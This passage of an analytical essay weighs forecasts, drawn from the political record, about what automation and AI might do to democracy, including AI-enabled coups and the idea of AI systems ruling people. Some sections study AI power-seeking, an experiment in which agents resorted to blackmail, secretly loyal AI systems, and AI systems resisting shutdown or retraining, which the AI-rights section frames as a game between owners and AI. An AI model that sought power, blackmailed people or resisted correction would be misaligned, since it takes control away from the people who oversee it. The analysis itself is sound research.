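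An agent that wanted power for its own sake should try to keep its authority even when the prompt gives it no reason to, when someone else could do the job as well, and when the wording resembles no familiar story. It should also be willing to pay for that authority. Seyedin and colleagues made office costly for their agents, which is a start, but the agents might have expected a good manager to raise everyone's earnings. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment on people avoids that problem by letting participants pay to choose between two outcomes they valued equally. Researchers could give an AI agent the same option. If it kept paying for the right to decide, without any instruction to seek control, that would be much better evidence of a desire for power than blackmail in a scenario that left it few other options.

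## Forecasts about AI that rest on the political record

Several writers have used theories about why rulers share power to predict what will happen to ordinary people once machines can do their work. Some forecasts are about people who would hold power through AI, such as a president with an automated army or the owners of a few enormous AI companies. Others are about AI systems that would hold power themselves.

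### Democracy as a passing trend

In the essay "Is Democracy a Fad?", the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel predicted that democracy would probably decline within the next several centuries. States are about five thousand years old, and until two hundred years ago nearly all of them were dictatorships. A few small Greek states came close to full democracy, but only for a couple of centuries. Garfinkel compared the rise of democracy with European witch-hunting, which surged around 1500, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished two centuries later. He gave about a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now.

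A simple rule gives a similar answer. If we happen to be observing a trend at a random moment in its life, one that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *T*) chance of lasting at least *T* more. For democracy over the next thousand years, that is:

200 / (200 + 1,000) ≈ 0.17

So the chance that the trend ends within that time is about 83 per cent. But the same rule gives democracy an 80 per cent chance (200/250) of lasting another fifty years. The fact that democracy was rare for so long is therefore weak evidence about the next few decades, when AI may change the most.

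Garfinkel's other argument, about causes, draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which industrial elites give people the vote more readily than landed elites do. On his account, factory owners also benefit from tax-funded schools. Industry brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and governments relied more on mass armies in the early stages of industrialisation.

Automation could reverse much of this. If machines did all the work and fighting, people would gain nothing by going on strike or refusing to serve, and automated police could put down a revolt. Elites would also have more to fear from voters, because most people might live on welfare payments and demand much larger ones. Garfinkel pictured democracy as growing in the period between industrialisation and automation. He put little trust in the theory, which he said leaves out culture.

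### Governments that live on rents

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, compares future governments with oil states. Most governments pay for schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government that got its money from a few AI companies would lose that reason, and companies that no longer needed their staff would have less reason to treat them well. The main danger in this version is neglect, rather than the refusal to share power that Garfinkel expects from elites.

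But oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. *Position* (2026) uses the comparison with oil states to argue for a tax on AI. It claims that most Omanis live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

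Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, Oman's example is not very reassuring, since automated policing could remove that threat. But a ruler might also keep paying for hospitals out of pride, religion or habit, and we can't tell from two countries how often that happens.

### Losing influence without a tyrant

Unlike the forecasts so far, the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require anyone to decide that the public no longer matters, or any AI system to seek power. On this account, economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour. As AI takes over the labour, companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and the winners use their money to influence the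 law.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors describe two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't afford food or land because AI systems outbid them for resources. The first outcome leads to the second only if people also lose their property and welfare payments and nobody with power is willing to protect them.

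In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Petr Jedlička objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and expects people to notice what is happening and organise against it, perhaps before the technology arrives. English history gives this objection some support, since limiting the monarchs' power took a civil war, the execution of one king and the overthrow of another. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that a government with enough AI could predict protests and stop them. Both could be right at different times, in which case it matters a great deal whether people organise while employers and governments still need them.

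### Rich democracies and poor ones

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix is more optimistic about rich countries. He counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half were in countries with an income per head below $2,500, a third were in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none were in countries above $10,000. He thinks wealthy people mind taxes less as they get richer, and that parties that fail to help the victims of automation will lose elections. He is more worried about poorer countries, because companies with fully automated factories would have no reason to keep them where labour is cheap.

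These data are about how democracies collapse, so they are more relevant to existing democracies than theories of democratization are. But every rich democracy in the data needed its workers. Boix also acknowledges that elections protect people only if money doesn't determine policy. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012.

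In *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), Moritz von Knebel reaches a gloomier conclusion for different reasons. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, and puts more weight on equality, mass armies and educated workers. Part of his evidence is that countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is a poor test, because unarmed crowds and strikers have frightened many governments. His emphasis on armies is also shaky, since Treisman and Przeworski found that few rulers extended the vote to reward soldiers.

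Von Knebel's more original argument is that democracies last partly because they have tended to process information better than dictatorships. Soviet planners, for example, never managed to handle all the information that a central plan required. AI might be able to handle it, and dictatorships could then lose one of their main disadvantages even if nothing changed in how people gain the vote.

Von Knebel and Boix disagree about whether wealth from AI will be easy to move abroad. Boix expects it to be, which would make its owners less afraid of democracy because voters could not tax them heavily. Von Knebel worries that data and computing power may be more tied to one place, like oil wells. A data centre is hard to move, although the software inside it isn't. But mobile wealth has both benefits and drawbacks for people without wages, because its owners tolerate democracy only to the extent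 that voters can't take much from them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes one way an established democracy could end, which none of the above explains. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to help. Someone who controlled enough military robots could seize power without their help, and past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person, such as the head of the company that built them. On this forecast, one person with the means and the desire might be enough to end a democracy, even if most of the elite didn't turn against it.

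### Why democracy might survive automation

Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials when it discovered oil, and it remains one. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic ones did not. So institutions can outlast some of the economic conditions that helped create them.

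A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that its contrast between Norway and Congo proves little, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Norway is also a mild test of how a government treats people it doesn't need, because its government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and police.

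Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fitted only about 5 per cent of the democratisations that Treisman studied. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the theory in detail, but it is less damaging to the general forecast, because popular mobilisation came before at least three quarters of those democratisations, whatever the rulers were thinking. If automated police could prevent crowds from forming, they would remove one of the most common precursors to the fall of a dictatorship.

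Elites may also stay divided. AI companies can compete by training better models, while oil producers cannot improve oil in the same way, so competition may leave AI owners with smaller profits than the comparison with oil states implies. Rivalry may also limit manipulation. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites that need majority approval and can use AI to change people's opinions cheaply. In the model, a single elite has a reason to polarise the public. Competition between two elites can reverse that incentive, but the outcome is less certain, so division does not guarantee less manipulation.

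Abundance might make rulers more generous. In the invented example from the section on formal models, the poor earned 40 a year out of a national income of 100. If AI raised that income to 10,000 and the elite received all of it, the elite could still give the poor 40 a year by spending 0.4 per cent of its income. Giving them the vote could cost the elite much more, because voters could then choose their own share. So abundance is a better reason to expect welfare payments than to expect democracy. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies that looked after their people, as some Gulf monarchies do, might be the most stable of all.

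Even a tiny cost is too much for a ruler who gives other people's welfare no weight. In Esteban and his co-authors' model of mass killing, if people produce nothing but have a guaranteed share of the state's income, a purely selfish ruling group always gains by reducing their number. That part of the model has little evidence behind it and assumes rulers without any scruples, but it does suggest that a basic income would be safer if recipients had some way to defend it.

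Nobody has been able to test these replies under anything like full automation, because governments and employers still depend heavily on people in late 2026. Kulveit and colleagues put workers' share of American national income at around 60 per cent and describe it as stable for over a century, but Boix reports a fall from about 64 per cent in the postwar decades to 58 per cent. Taxes on companies made up only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Armies also still rely on human soldiers. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce the number of soldiers needed but not to replace them entirely in the near term, though he relies on studies from 2010 and 2014.

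### If the rulers were AI systems

An AI system that ruled people would differ from past rulers in more ways than a president with robot soldiers would. The table covers six things that have restrained rulers or ended their rule.

| Restraint | People ruling through AI | AI systems ruling people |
|---|---|---|
| Need for workers | Fades as machines replace them | Lasts until machines can build and repair one another |
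| Threat of revolt | Weakens with automated police and armies | Serious while people can switch the systems off |
| Divided rulers | Likely, unless one person controls the armed forces | Possible, but copies of one system may cooperate |
| Rulers' mistakes | Probably fewer, and harder to exploit | Likely at first, but possibly harmless to the ruler later |
| Credible guarantees | Possible while courts or rivals can enforce them | Possible if people can check what a system wants |
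| Shared moral culture | Shared by rulers, but not necessarily by their machines | Partial, through training on human writing |

An AI system that took power soon would still need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Rulers who needed workers have often held them by force, so this need would protect people's lives better than their freedom. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots that match people at every task would require significant technical progress. Once such robots existed, a ruler would have no economic reason to enslave people or to keep them alive.

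An AI system that people could still switch off would have a reason to bargain with them, but also a reason to attack them. Like civilians in a guerrilla war, people might be in more danger while they had some power left than after they had lost it. Even so, a system that people could no longer threaten could still harm them by taking land or energy they needed.

Divided elites have sometimes given people the vote to win their support. Competing AI systems might also seek human allies if people still had legal authority or could run useful equipment. If people had nothing to offer, they would not benefit from the competition, and a war between AI systems could kill many bystanders. Copies of the same system might not compete, since they would have the same training and possibly the same goals.

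Mistakes contributed to about three quarters of the democratisations in Treisman's study. Better information could make them rarer. If a ruler has a 3 per cent chance each year of making a fatal mistake, he has about a 22 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. If AI reduces the yearly chance to 0.3 per cent, he has an 86 per cent chance:

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22  0.997⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86

These figures are invented, and an AI system might make mistakes that no person would. But a mistake brings down a ruler only if somebody can take advantage of it. When Galtieri lost the Falklands War, Argentina had political parties and voters ready to replace the generals. Humans who had lost their weapons and their ability to organise might be unable to remove an AI ruler even after it blundered.

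Guarantees could in principle be easier to get from AI systems than from human rulers. If researchers could reliably check what a system wanted, as they can't with a ruler, its promise to spare people might not need enforcing. Forethought warns that hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect, so nobody should count on such checks yet. Without them, people face the commitment problem that made the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model refuse the elite's promises. South Africa's white minority could rely partly on its businesses and skills to make a new government keep its word, but people in an automated economy would have little comparable leverage.

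Moral culture has also restrained rulers, most clearly when British voters turned against slavery. It sometimes leads soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd. A robot army might remove this restraint, or strengthen it if its makers trained it to refuse illegal orders no matter who gave them. Forethought recommends rules requiring this, along with buying military AI from several suppliers so that nobody can command enough of it to stage a coup.

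Whether an AI ruler would share human morality depends on its training, and the ruler might also influence human morality. French aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, partly because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. AI systems could supply any ruler with brilliant defenders, although they could do the same for the ruler's critics.

### Giving AI systems legal rights

People are dominant for now because they own AI systems and can switch them off. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that humans make a concession while they are still dominant, by letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Salib and Goldstein see no need to give AI systems the vote.

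Their argument applies to systems that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and are at least moderately powerful. The owner of such a system has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off with peace. Some invented payoffs have this structure:

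| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3 each | Humans 0, AI 4 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 4, AI 0 | 1 each |

A promise not to switch the systems off would not solve the problem. People could break it whenever keeping it went against their interests, and as *Beyond Control*, a sympathetic summary of the proposal, explains, a small shift in the balance of power could restart the conflict. A contract in which both sides renounced war would be no better, because the side that lost a war would no longer exist to enforce it.

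Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary trade. A system might provide a cancer cure in return for computing power that it could use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and over time the deals would be worth far more than a victory. If continued trade adds *T* to each side's payoff, but only when both keep the peace, and a side thinks the other has a chance *p* of attacking, peace is its better choice when:

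*p* < (*T* − 1)/*T*

When *T* is 10, each side should keep the peace unless it thinks the other is more than 90 per cent likely to attack. When *T* is 2, the threshold is 50 per cent. War is possible even when trade is valuable, because a side that is sure the other will attack does best to attack too. If *T* falls to 1 or below, the original dilemma returns.

A lot depends on whether people will have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will for longer than most expect, because of *comparative advantage*. An AI system that can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would do better to pay a person $15 an hour to clean a laboratory than to spend its own time cleaning. But if the owner can run another copy of the system, with a robot body, for $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than that to clean. Comparative advantage can therefore leave people with work that pays too little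 to live on.

AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, raises this problem and several others, including which AI systems should get rights, whether companies could profit from making systems that had them, and whether AI systems might fight one another. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not remove every danger. But they argue that rights would also make punishment possible, because a system with property could lose it for breaking the law, while one that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has nothing to lose.

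The proposal could also make gradual disempowerment more likely. AI systems that kept their earnings could come to own much of the economy, which is the shift in control of resources that Kulveit and colleagues fear. People could steadily lose influence even if peace lasted. Salib and Goldstein compare AI systems with corporations, which already have these rights and have their own goals. But corporations are easier to control because their human directors and shareholders can go to prison or lose their savings.

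The concession might make sense while neither side could easily defeat the other. It would not bind an AI system that became strong enough to ignore the courts, unless that system still gained from trade or valued keeping its word.

### Which forecasts the record supports

The political record supports the prediction that rulers who no longer need people's work will have less reason to invest in them. Armed groups in Congo changed how they ruled when other ways of making money became more profitable, and many oil states have neglected their citizens. But neglect is only a tendency, and Oman is an exception. Fewer dictatorships will probably become democracies if AI makes protests easier to prevent, although a dictator's rivals could still overthrow him.

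Predicting that rich democracies will collapse requires more assumptions. Someone who wants to end democracy has to gain control of the police and army, or voters have to lose their influence so gradually that they fail to act in time. Data on past breakdowns suggest that rich democracies survive, but the data come from countries that needed workers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a breakdown of democratic institutions as a *tail risk*, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences, and thinks AI could also bring great abundance and freedom. That seems fair given how little the political record can settle here, though it doesn't give precise odds.

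A forecast of mass poverty or killing needs still more support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentrated power is not enough for a catastrophe, and that a forecaster also has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. People with AI-backed power could afford to feed everyone, so anyone who forecasts starvation has to assume either that they don't care at all or that competition prevents them from acting on their concern.

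Forecasts about AI that rest on the political record are missing an assumption about what AI systems would want. We can use the record to identify restraints that an AI system might lack, but not to learn whether such a system would want anything that required it to harm people.
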